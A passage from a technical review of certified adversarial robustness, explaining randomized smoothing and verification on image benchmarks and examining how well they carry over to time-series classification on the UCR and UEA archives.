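# Certified robustness for time-series classification: how it differs from image benchmarks, and which datasets are used

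## What a robustness certificate is, and how it is measured on images

Time-series classification assigns one label to a whole sequence of time-ordered measurements. For example, an electrode on the chest measures a voltage several hundred times a second, a program cuts out the 140 readings around one heartbeat, and a classifier, today usually a neural network, labels the beat normal or premature. A series with one measured channel is univariate, and one with several channels recorded together is multivariate. Certified robustness is the attempt to prove that the label cannot change when the readings change a little. Most of its methods, and the conventions for reporting their results, come from work on images, so this section starts with images.

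If a small random error is added to each of the 140 readings, the network will most likely give the same label as before. But errors of the same size, chosen with knowledge of the network, may change the label from "normal" to "premature" even though a cardiologist sees the same beat. A change chosen in this way is called an adversarial perturbation, or often an "attack", although the mathematics does not require an attacker. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on robust networks, credits the discovery to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues framed the evasion of a classifier as a minimisation problem, and Szegedy and colleagues found that image networks fail under changes too slight to see. The tutorial treats such inputs as the worst case of ordinary noise, easy to compute but unlikely to occur by chance.

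The most common response is to make the network harder to fool and then test it. Adversarial training, the best-established method, searches during training for the most harmful perturbation of each example and teaches the network to withstand it. The search is only approximate, so a network that withstands the perturbations it finds may still fail on others. Many defences that seemed sound when published were later broken by stronger or better-tuned attacks. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that covers every perturbation within a specified set.

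A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no perturbation in a given set changes the decision. That set is called the threat model. In much of the image work, it is a ball around the input in Euclidean (l2) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each reading. The l2 radius is the largest distance from the input at which the proof still holds. Shifting all 140 readings of the heartbeat by 0.01 is a perturbation of l2 size 0.12, and so is shifting a single reading by 0.12. A certificate of radius 0.2 covers both.

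Such a certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If the network is confidently wrong about the beat, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the ball. Brau and colleagues point out that a network may also resist every perturbation of a given size without anyone being able to prove it. Conversely, a classifier can have exact certificates but little robustness. For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, the distance from an input x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, so every input has an exact certificate, but all of these distances may be tiny.

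### Randomized smoothing

Certificates for large networks usually come from randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by a vote over many noisy copies of it and derives the radius from the vote shares. Lecuyer and colleagues first obtained a guarantee this way, and Li and colleagues improved it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved the version that is now standard. The procedure starts from any trained network, called the base classifier, and a noise level sigma (σ), the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. For one input, it runs as follows.

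1. Make a small batch of noisy copies (100 in their experiments) by adding independent Gaussian noise to every value of the input. Run the base classifier on each copy and take the most frequent class as a guess at the winner.
2. Make a fresh and much larger batch (100,000 copies) and count the votes for the guessed class. The second batch has to be separate, because votes that have already picked the winner would overstate its share.
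3. Turn the count into a lower bound p on the true probability of that class under noise. The bound is a Clopper–Pearson confidence limit, which exceeds the true probability in at most a fraction α of cases; α is usually 0.001.
4. If p is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return the class together with the radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Only p is known about the base classifier, so the proof must cover the classifier that would lose the most votes from this move. Cohen and colleagues use the reasoning behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma in hypothesis testing to show that this classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. After the move, it still votes for the winning class with probability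 Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The argument uses no property of the network, so smoothing works with any architecture. The ball cannot be made larger using the vote shares alone, because for every perturbation outside it, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its decision.

With more than two classes, the full theorem also uses the runner-up's probability. If p is a lower bound on the winner's probability and q is an upper bound on the runner-up's, the radius is (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). The procedure above groups all the other classes together and sets q = 1 − p, which gives the two-class form. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that the two-class radius never exceeds the full one, and that it gives no positive radius when the winner's probability is one half or less, where the full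 formula still can.

The number of noisy copies limits the radius that can be certified. Suppose 1,000 noisy copies of the heartbeat are all classified as "normal", with α = 0.001. If the true probability of a "normal" vote were p, a unanimous result would have probability p^1000. The lower bound is the p at which this equals 0.001, which is 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.9931. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, the radius cannot exceed 2.46σ, even for a base classifier that outputs "normal" for every input. If ten of the copies are classified differently, the bound falls to about 0.976 and the radius to 1.98σ. If only 540 copies are classified as "normal", the bound is below one half and the procedure abstains.

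More copies raise this limit slowly. If all the votes agree, 10,000 copies allow a certified radius of 3.2σ, and 100,000 allow 3.8σ. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying 4σ takes roughly 100,000 copies, but their formula gives about 220,000.

A much larger radius thus requires a larger σ, but strong noise destroys the visible content of an image, as Goli and Farnia (2024) observe in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing*. The vote then splits, and the radius may shrink even though σ has grown. The base classifier also has to learn to classify noisy inputs, which ordinary training does not include. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy copies with the same σ as in the vote, and certified accuracy fell when the two noise levels differed.

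The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier (the vote), not to the base network. It holds with high probability, since for each input the chance that an unlucky draw of noise has produced too large a radius is at most α. Everyday prediction can use far fewer copies than certification, but then abstains more often. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, a vote of 100 copies abstained on 12% of test images and a vote of 10,000 on 1%. An adversary could raise the abstention rate by moving an input close to the edge of its ball, where the vote is nearly even.

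### Formal verification

Formal verification analyzes the network without noise or voting and gives a deterministic proof that its output has a stated property. A complete verifier translates the network into constraints, with linear equations for each layer and a choice between two cases for every ReLU unit, a common type of unit that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. It adds constraints for the permitted changes to the input and for the condition that some other class scores at least as high as the predicted one. A solver then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution is a counterexample, and a proof that none exists is a certificate. The number of cases can double with every ReLU unit, which makes large networks hard to verify. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues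 knew of no exact method that had verified networks with more than about 100,000 activations.

Bound propagation is faster than exact verification but less precise. In its simplest form, it replaces every input value with an interval and carries the intervals through the network layer by layer. For example, if one reading may lie anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and another from 0.4 to 0.6, a unit that computes twice the first minus the second must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. If the lower bound on the predicted class's score at the last layer is above the upper bound for every other class, no perturbation in the set can change the label. The intervals always contain the true range of values but are usually wider, and the excess tends to grow with depth. The method may therefore fail to certify an input that is in fact safe, so a failure to certify is not evidence of a counterexample.

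When such a proof succeeds, it holds with certainty and applies to the deployed network itself. Smoothing's guarantee holds only with high probability and applies to a smoothed version of the network, but the method only requires running the network many times. In 2019 it was the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-size ImageNet images.

Another deterministic method builds the proof into the architecture. A network is L-Lipschitz if its vector of class scores never changes by more than L times the change in the input. For such a network, the gap between the top two scores, divided by √2·L, is an l2 certificate that can be computed in a single run. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a value of L for any ordinary feed-forward network, but this value is usually so large that the certificate is useless. Researchers therefore design layers with a constant of 1 and train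 the network to have a large gap between the top two scores.

### The image protocol

Certified robustness on images is commonly measured on two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet contains photographs in a thousand classes, which networks usually receive at 224 by 224 pixels. Cohen and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 500 ImageNet images. They used σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on both datasets, and also σ = 0.12 on CIFAR-10. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on the graphics cards of the time.

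The units of a certified radius depend on whether noise is added before or after the image is standardised. Image networks normally expect standardised input, where each colour channel has the dataset's mean subtracted and is then divided by its standard deviation. Cohen and colleagues added the noise first, so their radii refer to the original pixel scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviations are close to 0.2, so a radius of 0.5 in pixel units would be about 2.5 in standardised units for the same guarantee. To compare their results with earlier methods that standardised first, they switched to that order and warned that those radii do not match the others in their paper. *RRISE* (2026) still adds noise first, then clips the noisy pixels to the range from 0 to 1 before normalising. Its smoothing baseline uses between 500 and 10,000 draws with a Clopper–Pearson bound.

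The main measure is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to radius r or more. At radius zero, it equals the smoothed classifier's accuracy. It falls gradually as r increases, then drops to zero at the maximum radius that σ and the number of draws allow. A radius of 1.0 allows a change of the full 255 grey levels in one pixel, 25 levels in each of 100 pixels, or 8 levels in each of 1,000 pixels.

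Many papers summarise the certified-accuracy curve with the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) surveyed papers at leading conferences from 2020 to 2024 and found that eight of the ten that claimed a new best result with a customised model reported ACR. They want the field to abandon ACR because it rewards further gains on inputs that are already easy.

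Results can be compared only if every part of the protocol is the same. For example, Goli and Farnia ran their ImageNet experiments on a subset of ten classes to save computation, so their percentages cannot be compared with results for all thousand classes.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives the most useful figures on the current state of smoothing for images. It tests a 2023 method by Carlini and colleagues, which passes each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before an ordinary classifier classifies it. It also tests a new method, in which a second smoothed network sets σ for each input. The certificate is valid as long as the choice of σ is provably constant around the input, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

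| Classifier | σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 |
| Same method | 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 |
| Diffusion denoising, measured by Sun and colleagues | 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Same method | 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

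The best certified accuracy in 2019 at radius 0.5 was 49%, with σ = 0.25. It has since risen by about 15 percentage points, and by about as much at radius 1.0. Much of this gain must come from the base classifier, since the radius formula is the same. Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a mid-sized image network, while the newer system combines a denoiser of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million. The newer system also achieved its results with 10,000 draws per image instead of 100,000, even though using fewer draws lowers the largest radius that can be certified.

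Dual smoothing's reported relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 are over an earlier method that also adapts the noise to the input. In the table, a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than dual smoothing at all three radii, and a fixed σ of 1.0 does better at radius 2.0. Dual smoothing offers a single classifier that works tolerably at every radius, for users who cannot say in advance which radius they need.

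Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved less. The best result at radius 0.5 rose from 43% in 2019 to 57% with diffusion denoising, and at radius 1.0 it rose from 22% to just under 29%. With 10,000 draws on a newer graphics card, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds to certify one input by standard smoothing and 23 seconds by the dual method.

Deterministic methods now scale to large models. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz networks of one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and raised certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz models by up to 8% at radius 1. Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods against l2 perturbations.

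### What the protocol assumes about its inputs

All of these figures depend on properties of the data that image researchers rarely have to mention. One is that every input has the same size. An l2 radius is hard to interpret without knowing the number of values in the input, as a proof by Cohen and colleagues shows. They take an image with twice the width and height, average each block of four pixels, and apply the classifier for the small image. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the large image can be given noise with twice the σ for the same vote, which doubles its certified radius. This doesn't matter within CIFAR-10, because all its images are the same size. But recordings of single heartbeats vary in length, since heartbeats last longer at rest than during exercise, and the Euclidean distance between a series of 140 readings and one of 150 is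 not defined.

The inputs must also be complete. Smoothing adds noise to numbers, and a Euclidean ball contains only inputs with a number in every position. If an electrode loses contact for a tenth of a second, readings are missing rather than slightly changed, so the recording falls outside the ball.

Images also share a scale. Pixels run from 0 to 1, and standardisation applies the same few constants to the whole dataset, so a radius is easy to convert between pixel units and standardised units. In time-series work, each series is often rescaled by its own mean and standard deviation instead, so the unit of the radius differs from one series to the next.

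A classifier's decision should stay constant only where the true label does. For photographs, it is safe to assume that the label stays constant within the usual radii. A photograph of a bird still shows the same bird after 1,000 of its pixels change by 8 grey levels. For heartbeats, the Euclidean (l2) distance between two traces may not reflect whether they have the same label. Moving a spike of height 3 by one time step along an otherwise flat trace produces an l2 distance of 4.2, but no cardiologist would relabel the beat. Erasing a wave of height 0.3 that is three readings wide produces a distance of only 0.5, but the diagnosis may depend on that wave.

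## The UCR and UEA archives as test beds for certificates

Most published results on time-series classification use datasets from two public archives. The University of California, Riverside (UCR) maintains a univariate archive, and the University of East Anglia (UEA) started a multivariate one. The series vary widely in length and scale, and most of the test sets are much smaller than CIFAR-10's, so radii and percentages that are easy to interpret for images need some conversion for these datasets.

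### What the archives contain

Eamonn Keogh's group at Riverside released the UCR archive in 2002 with 16 datasets. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, recall that in the field's first decade the vast majority of papers tested on a single artificial dataset of their authors' own making. The archive grew to 45 datasets, then to 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018. The 2015 version has series of 24 to 2,709 readings, training sets of 16 to 8,926 series, and 2 to 60 classes, according to *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018), a review that ran neural networks on all 85 datasets. The data fall into seven domains: outlines traced from images, sensor readings, motion capture, spectrographs, electrocardiograms, electric devices and simulations.

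Each dataset has one default split into training and test series. Keogh's group fixed the split so that anyone who re-implements a deterministic method can check that the results match exactly. However, the 2015 expansion accidentally swapped the training and test sets of 14 datasets, and the 2018 version swapped them back.

Some of the newer UCR datasets contain series with gaps or unequal lengths. The files pad shorter series with NaN ("not a number") to match the longest one and leave missing readings as they are. Dau and colleagues deliberately give no advice on handling unequal lengths. These files need repair before smoothing, because NaN plus Gaussian noise is still NaN. The download also contains repaired copies, with gaps interpolated and shorter series padded with low-amplitude noise, but many users drop the affected datasets instead. *Backpropagation-free Deep Learning for Time-Series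 Classification* (2026) kept 112 of the 128 datasets after removing those with gaps or unequal lengths.

*The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* introduced the multivariate archive with 30 datasets and described multivariate research as a decade behind univariate research. Most of the datasets record human movement, brain and heart signals, or sound. They have between 2 and 1,345 channels, 8 to 17,984 time steps and 2 to 39 classes, and their test sets contain 15 to 25,000 series. Four have series of unequal length. *Benchmarking Multivariate Time Series Classification Algorithms* (2020) left those four out to concentrate on classification rather than preprocessing, and later comparisons have often used the remaining 26.

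Results reported under the same dataset name may not come from the same data. *TimeMIL* (2024) lists 30 test series for ERing, a set of hand postures recorded by a finger ring, while the archive's current maintainers list 270. For HandMovementDirection, a set of brain recordings, the paper lists 320 training and 147 test series, about twice the archive's 160 and 74.

Several newer collections try to address the archives' limits. *Bake off redux* (2023), a comparison of recent univariate classifiers, added some new data, adapted regression problems and corrected versions of unused UCR datasets. In *MONSTER*, Dempster, Foumani and colleagues (2025) object to the small size of the older datasets. The median dataset has 217 examples in the UCR archive and 255 in the UEA archive. They argue that this favours models that minimise variance and gives little weight to whether a method scales. Their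 repository has 29 much larger datasets, according to *A Simple State Space Model Excels at Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2026).

In *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*, Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) expanded the UEA archive from 30 to 133 datasets, 18 of them from MONSTER, and renamed it Multiverse. Nine of the 133 have unequal lengths and five have missing values. Multiverse also includes repaired copies of these 14, mostly made by linear interpolation across gaps and resampling to a common length. More than three quarters of the datasets record motion or biological signals. For routine work, Middlehurst and colleagues recommend a more balanced core of 66 datasets, all complete and of equal length.

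They kept five datasets out of the core because it is doubtful whether the series contain any information about the label. On four of these, always predicting the most common class was the best approach. Such data would make certification results look misleadingly good, because a classifier that always predicts the most common class gets the largest radius that smoothing can certify on every series of that class.

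### The datasets used for certificates

Work on certificates has used very few of the datasets in these archives. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied Gaussian smoothing to six UCR datasets. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) used the same six datasets, plus three multivariate ones, for certificates about features such as a series' mean.

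| Dataset | Source | Training series | Test series | Classes | Channels × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | UCR | 467 | 3,840 | 3 | 1 × 166 |
| SyntheticControl | UCR | 300 | 300 | 6 | 1 × 60 |
| CBF | UCR | 30 | 900 | 3 | 1 × 128 |
| CricketX, CricketY, CricketZ | UCR | 390 each | 390 each | 12 | 1 × 300 |
| Character Trajectories | UEA | 1,422 | 1,436 | 20 | 3 × 182 |
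| HAPT | UCI repository | not stated | not stated | 12 | 6 × 200 |
| WISDM | Kwapisz and colleagues, 2011 | not stated | not stated | 6 | 3 × 200 |

ChlorineConcentration has by far the largest test set of the six univariate datasets. Dong and colleagues classify it as sensor data, while *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023) lists it as simulated. Belkhouja and Doppa found pairs of series in it that belong to different classes but are at most 0.3 apart in l2 distance. If a classifier labels both series in such a pair correctly, their certified l2 balls cannot overlap, so the two radii add up to at most 0.3, whatever the certification method.

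SyntheticControl and CBF are simulated datasets. The classes of SyntheticControl are patterns on an industrial control chart, such as a steady trend or a sudden shift, and at least one algorithm classifies its test set without error. Belkhouja and Doppa list its series length as 30, while Dong and colleagues give 60. CBF stands for cylinder, bell and funnel, the three shapes that a classifier has to find in a noisy series. Dau and colleagues report that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test series the label of the closest training series, has an error rate of 14.8% on CBF. Smoothing the series first reduces the error rate to 5.5%. The fine detail that noise destroys evidently matters little to the label, so CBF is an easy test for a method that adds noise.

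The three Cricket datasets each record a cricket umpire's hand signals on one axis of an accelerometer. The tasks are closely related, so a method that does well on one will probably do well on the other two. Dau and colleagues relay the criticism that none of the twelve classes stands for "no signal", although the umpire gives no signal for perhaps 99% of a game. A certificate on this data therefore covers only the recorded signals, not how the classifier would label ordinary movement.

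Among the multivariate datasets, only Character Trajectories belongs to the original UEA archive. Each series records a pen writing one of 20 characters. The archived series have 60 to 182 time steps, and Belkhouja and Doppa use inputs of length 182. WISDM holds accelerometer readings from people doing activities such as walking, jogging and sitting. Multiverse now includes the MONSTER version of WISDM, with 11,989 training and 5,177 test series. Each series in that version is a window of 100 readings, or five seconds, while Belkhouja and Doppa use windows of 200. HAPT (Human Activities and Postural Transitions), which is not in Multiverse, also covers changes of posture, such as standing up.

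### Z-normalisation

Each series in the 2015 version of the UCR archive is already z-normalised, meaning it has been shifted and rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one. Dau and colleagues defend this with the example of GunPoint, a dataset in which actors either aim a replica gun or point a finger while a camera tracks the hand. A classifier that used the absolute height of the hand would do slightly better on the recorded data, but it would fail if the camera zoomed in or an actor wore higher heels. For the datasets added in 2018, the archive provides raw readings where possible, so it now contains both raw and normalised series. Of the 85 datasets that *Time Series Classification through Diffeomorphic Time Warping (DiffTW)* (2026) selected, 70 came z-normalised and nine needed normalising by hand.

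If a heartbeat recording has a standard deviation of s millivolts before z-normalisation, a radius r on the normalised series corresponds to an l2 error of very nearly s·r millivolts. With r = 0.5, that is 0.1 millivolts for a beat with s = 0.2, but only 0.01 millivolts for a nearly flat trace with s = 0.02. Both series count equally towards certified accuracy. A z-normalised file does not contain s, so users cannot convert a radius back into physical units.

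In a working system, errors enter the raw readings before normalisation. Normalisation then removes a constant offset of any size, as well as a change of gain, because they affect only the mean and the standard deviation. A certificate computed on the stored files also covers normalised series shifted by a small constant, which such a system would never pass to the classifier. For other errors, normalising again can slightly increase the distance between the clean and the disturbed series, by at most about 0.02% at r = 0.5 and 166 readings.

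Researchers don't all normalise in the same way. *Backpropagation-free Deep Learning for Time-Series Classification* standardises each time step by its own mean and standard deviation across the training set. An l2 ball in these units allows larger raw errors at time steps where the training series vary more.

### What a radius means per time step

A z-normalised series has a standard deviation of one, so an error of l2 size r, spread evenly over T readings, changes each reading by r/√T standard deviations. For ChlorineConcentration, where T = 166, a radius of 0.5 allows an even change of 0.039 standard deviations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1 (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the same radius allows an even change of 0.009, or 2.3 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

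| Input | Values | Even change per value at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SyntheticControl | 60 | 0.065 |
| CBF | 128 | 0.044 |
| ChlorineConcentration | 166 | 0.039 |
| CricketX, Y or Z | 300 | 0.029 |
| Character Trajectories | 546 | 0.021 |
| WISDM | 600 | 0.020 |
| HAPT | 1,200 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.009 |
| ImageNet image | 150,528 | 0.0013 |

The unit is one standard deviation for the series (assuming the multivariate ones have standardised channels) and the full range from black to white for the images. The colour channels of CIFAR-10 have standard deviations near 0.2, so a change of 0.009 is about 0.045 standard deviations. A radius of 0.5 therefore allows roughly the same change in standard deviations on CIFAR-10 as on CBF or ChlorineConcentration. On SyntheticControl, it allows more than twice the change per reading that it allows on CricketX.

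The number of values per series varies much more in the UEA archive. A PenDigits series has 16 values (2 channels and 8 time steps), while a DuckDuckGeese series has 363,150 (1,345 channels and 270 time steps). If the channels are standardised, an L2 radius of 0.5 allows every value to change by 0.125 standard deviations in PenDigits, but by only 0.0008 in DuckDuckGeese.

A common scale for such data is r/√T, where T becomes the number of channels times the length if the series is multivariate. If every reading changes by at most r/√T, the total l2 change is at most r, so the certificate applies. The scale also stays the same when only the sampling rate increases. For example, if a device records a heartbeat at twice the rate and the classifier averages each pair of readings, the radius grows by a factor of √2, by the argument that Cohen and colleagues made for enlarged images. √T grows by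 the same factor, so r/√T is unchanged.

The scale r/√T is less fair to recordings that are longer because they cover more time. If a recording includes an extra second of baseline that the classifier ignores, r stays the same but r/√T falls, although the decision is no more fragile. The scale also describes only errors that are spread across the recording. A single faulty reading may be off by the full r, which is half a standard deviation at r = 0.5, whatever the length. For isolated spikes on z-normalised data, r itself is the comparable number, so a study should report both r and r/√T.

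The noise level σ applies to each reading, so using the same σ on two datasets does not make their certificates comparable. With 1,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, the radius cannot exceed 2.46σ, even if all the copies receive the same label. For a change spread evenly across the readings, smoothing can then certify at most 0.32σ per reading on SyntheticControl and 0.14σ on CricketX. A longer series can match a shorter one only if it can still be classified correctly under stronger noise.

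### Small test sets and comparison by rank

A certified accuracy measured on n test series has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true proportion. At a certified accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points for CricketX's 390 test series, 2.9 for SyntheticControl and 0.8 for ChlorineConcentration. At the same accuracy, it is 0.5 points for the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images but 2.2 for the subset of 500 ImageNet images that Cohen and colleagues certified, so image results are not always more precise. AtrialFibrillation in the UEA archive has only 15 test series, so each one accounts for 6.7 points of certified accuracy.

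Comparing two methods on the same test series is somewhat more precise, since only the series on which they differ matter. If, at some radius, method A certifies 18 CricketX series that method B does not, and B certifies 12 that A does not, then A leads by six series, or 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. A reader who sees only the two totals cannot calculate this standard error and has to assume a larger one.

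Dau and colleagues give an example of how fragile single splits are. A researcher asked them why his results for a deterministic classifier differed from theirs by up to 6% on some datasets. One group had stored the data to six decimal places and the other to eight, and this rounding caused the differences. On small test sets, often just one series had changed its label.

They recommend pooling the training and test series, drawing many new splits of the same sizes and averaging the results. Bagnall (2016), in *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off*, ran 18 algorithms on 85 datasets with 100 such resamples each and found only nine algorithms significantly more accurate than both standard benchmarks. Resampling is still common in 2026. For example, *Improving Multivariate Time Series Classification with Class-Wise Training and Model Aggregation* (2026) uses 30 resamples on each of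 25 UEA datasets. However, resampling would be wrong for some datasets, such as UCR's EthanolLevel, where the default split keeps each type of whisky bottle on one side only so that a classifier cannot succeed by recognising the bottle. Resampling also means retraining and recertifying a certified classifier for every split.

Archive studies usually compare classifiers by their ranks over many datasets, whereas image researchers compare curves of certified accuracy on two. The most accurate classifier on each dataset gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2 and so on, and each classifier's ranks are averaged across the datasets. A Friedman test checks whether the ranks differ at all. If they do, pairwise Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, show which classifiers differ significantly. A critical difference diagram places the average ranks on a line, where a bar joins classifiers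 that do not differ significantly.

The best average rank may be weak evidence that a classifier is better. Middlehurst and colleagues compared the published results of six classifiers on 25 UEA datasets. ConvTran, a transformer, had the best average rank, but HIVE-COTE 2.0, an older ensemble, won on the most datasets, and the difference between them was not significant. The researchers also found that 25 of 155 papers proposing new multivariate classifiers compared more algorithms than they used datasets, which makes it easy to mistake chance differences for progress.

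Six datasets are hardly enough for a test of this kind. If one method beats another on all six, the two-sided Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.03. A single loss, even by the smallest margin of the six, raises it to 0.06. If the three Cricket datasets count as one because they record the same gestures, four independent results remain, and even winning on all four gives p = 0.125.

The choice of datasets can also decide the outcome. Dau and colleagues demonstrated this with a worthless method that deletes the first quarter of every series before measuring Euclidean distance. It beat ordinary Euclidean distance on each of 20 selected UCR datasets, including CBF and ChlorineConcentration, but over all 85 it won on 19 and drew or lost on 66. Nothing suggests that Dong and colleagues, or Belkhouja and Doppa, picked their datasets for the results, but their selection cannot support a claim about time series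 in general.

Ranking certified classifiers would require one number per dataset, but a certificate study produces a curve of certified accuracy against radius. That number could be the certified accuracy at a fixed r/√T, where r is the radius and T is the series length. At 0.03 standard deviations per reading, for example, the radius would be 0.23 on SyntheticControl, 0.39 on ChlorineConcentration and 0.52 on CricketX. Since the curves of two methods may cross, a fair comparison would repeat the ranking at several values of r/√T.

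### Attacks across the archive, certificates on a handful

Attacks on time-series classifiers have been tested on much more of the UCR archive than certificates have. Fawaz and colleagues adapted two image attacks to time series in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019) and showed that they reduce a leading network's accuracy on the archive. *Deep learning for time series classification* (2020) reports attacks on 85 datasets with the original splits. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) ran five attacks on 71 datasets, and *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) tested defences without certificates against six attacks on all 128 datasets. Some attack studies also use small selections, such as *GENADA* (2026), which tests its attack method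 on three univariate datasets.

No known certified evaluation covers more of the archive than the six UCR datasets. Certificates and attacks also consider changes of different sizes. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* lets each reading change by up to 0.1. An l2 certificate needs a radius of 0.1·√T to cover every such change, which is 0.77 on SyntheticControl, 1.29 on ChlorineConcentration and 1.73 on CricketX. A radius of 0.5 on ChlorineConcentration guarantees the label only for changes of up to 0.039 on every reading, well under half of what the attacks allow.

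Certification takes too little computation to explain the narrow coverage. The six UCR datasets have 6,210 test series in total. Dong and colleagues found 1,000 noisy copies of each series sufficient, so certifying them all takes about 6.2 million runs of the base classifier for each noise level. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and needed a billion runs for the CIFAR-10 test set. A wider study would also have to train a network for each dataset and noise level, but most UCR training sets contain only a few hundred series.

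## Gaussian smoothing on six UCR datasets

In 2024, Dong and colleagues made the most direct transfer of the image protocol to time series, smoothing three kinds of network with Gaussian noise on six univariate UCR datasets. Earlier studies had mostly applied smoothing to forecasting, where the output is a future value instead of a label. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) adapted a variant of smoothing from images to univariate series, but as a defense against which to test its own attack. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) presents a quantum version. No known study from 2025 or 2026 has repeated or extended Dong and colleagues' experiment on UCR or UEA data, so most of what is known about l2 certificates on these archives comes from one table of their results.

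### The experiment

The three networks have different architectures. InceptionTime is convolutional, so it slides short filters along the series. LSTM-FCN adds a recurrent part, which processes the series one step at a time. MACNN combines convolution with attention, which weights some parts of the series more heavily than others.

Dong and colleagues trained each network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) on noisy series, with σ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6, and certified it with the same σ. All six datasets come z-normalised, so σ is in standard deviations of the series. On CIFAR-10, σ usually runs from 0.12 to 1.0 on the pixel scale, which is roughly 0.6 to 5 standard deviations of a colour channel. Most of the noise levels in the time-series experiment are therefore weak by image standards.

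The study used 1,000 noisy copies of each test series, compared with 100,000 per input in Cohen and colleagues' work, and the same error probability of 0.001. It compared four classifiers: a single network, an ensemble of five networks, and a single network with each of two kinds of mask. Testing these classifiers on six datasets, with three network architectures and five noise levels, gave 360 pairs of average certified radius (ACR) and accuracy.

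### One network, five masks

An ensemble averages the class scores of several networks that differ only in their random initialization. It usually gives steadier scores than one network, but five networks take five times as long to train. Dong and colleagues designed their self-ensemble to get the same effect from a single network.

1. During training, draw random masks that keep each time step with probability 0.9 and set the others to zero. Add Gaussian noise to each training series, apply its mask, and update the network on the result.
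2. Before certification, draw five masks and use the same five for every test series.
3. For each of the 1,000 noisy copies of a test series, apply the five masks in turn, run the network on each masked version and average the five sets of class scores. The class with the highest average gets one vote.
4. Turn the vote counts into a lower bound on the winner's probability and an upper bound on the runner-up's, and compute a radius from the two.

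The mask sets about a tenth of the readings to zero, which is the mean of a z-normalised series. Dong and colleagues call this binomial masking. In their other version, continuous masking, the kept readings form unbroken segments that together make up 90% of the series.

The masks do not weaken the certificate, because the network and its five fixed masks together form an ordinary function of the noisy series, and smoothing can certify any such function. The proof requires only that each class have a definite probability at each input, so fresh masks drawn independently of the noise would also work. Dong and colleagues nevertheless consider fixed masks essential, so that the same input always gives the same output. They acknowledge that, with fixed masks, results may depend on which five were drawn.

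### Does lower variance give a larger radius?

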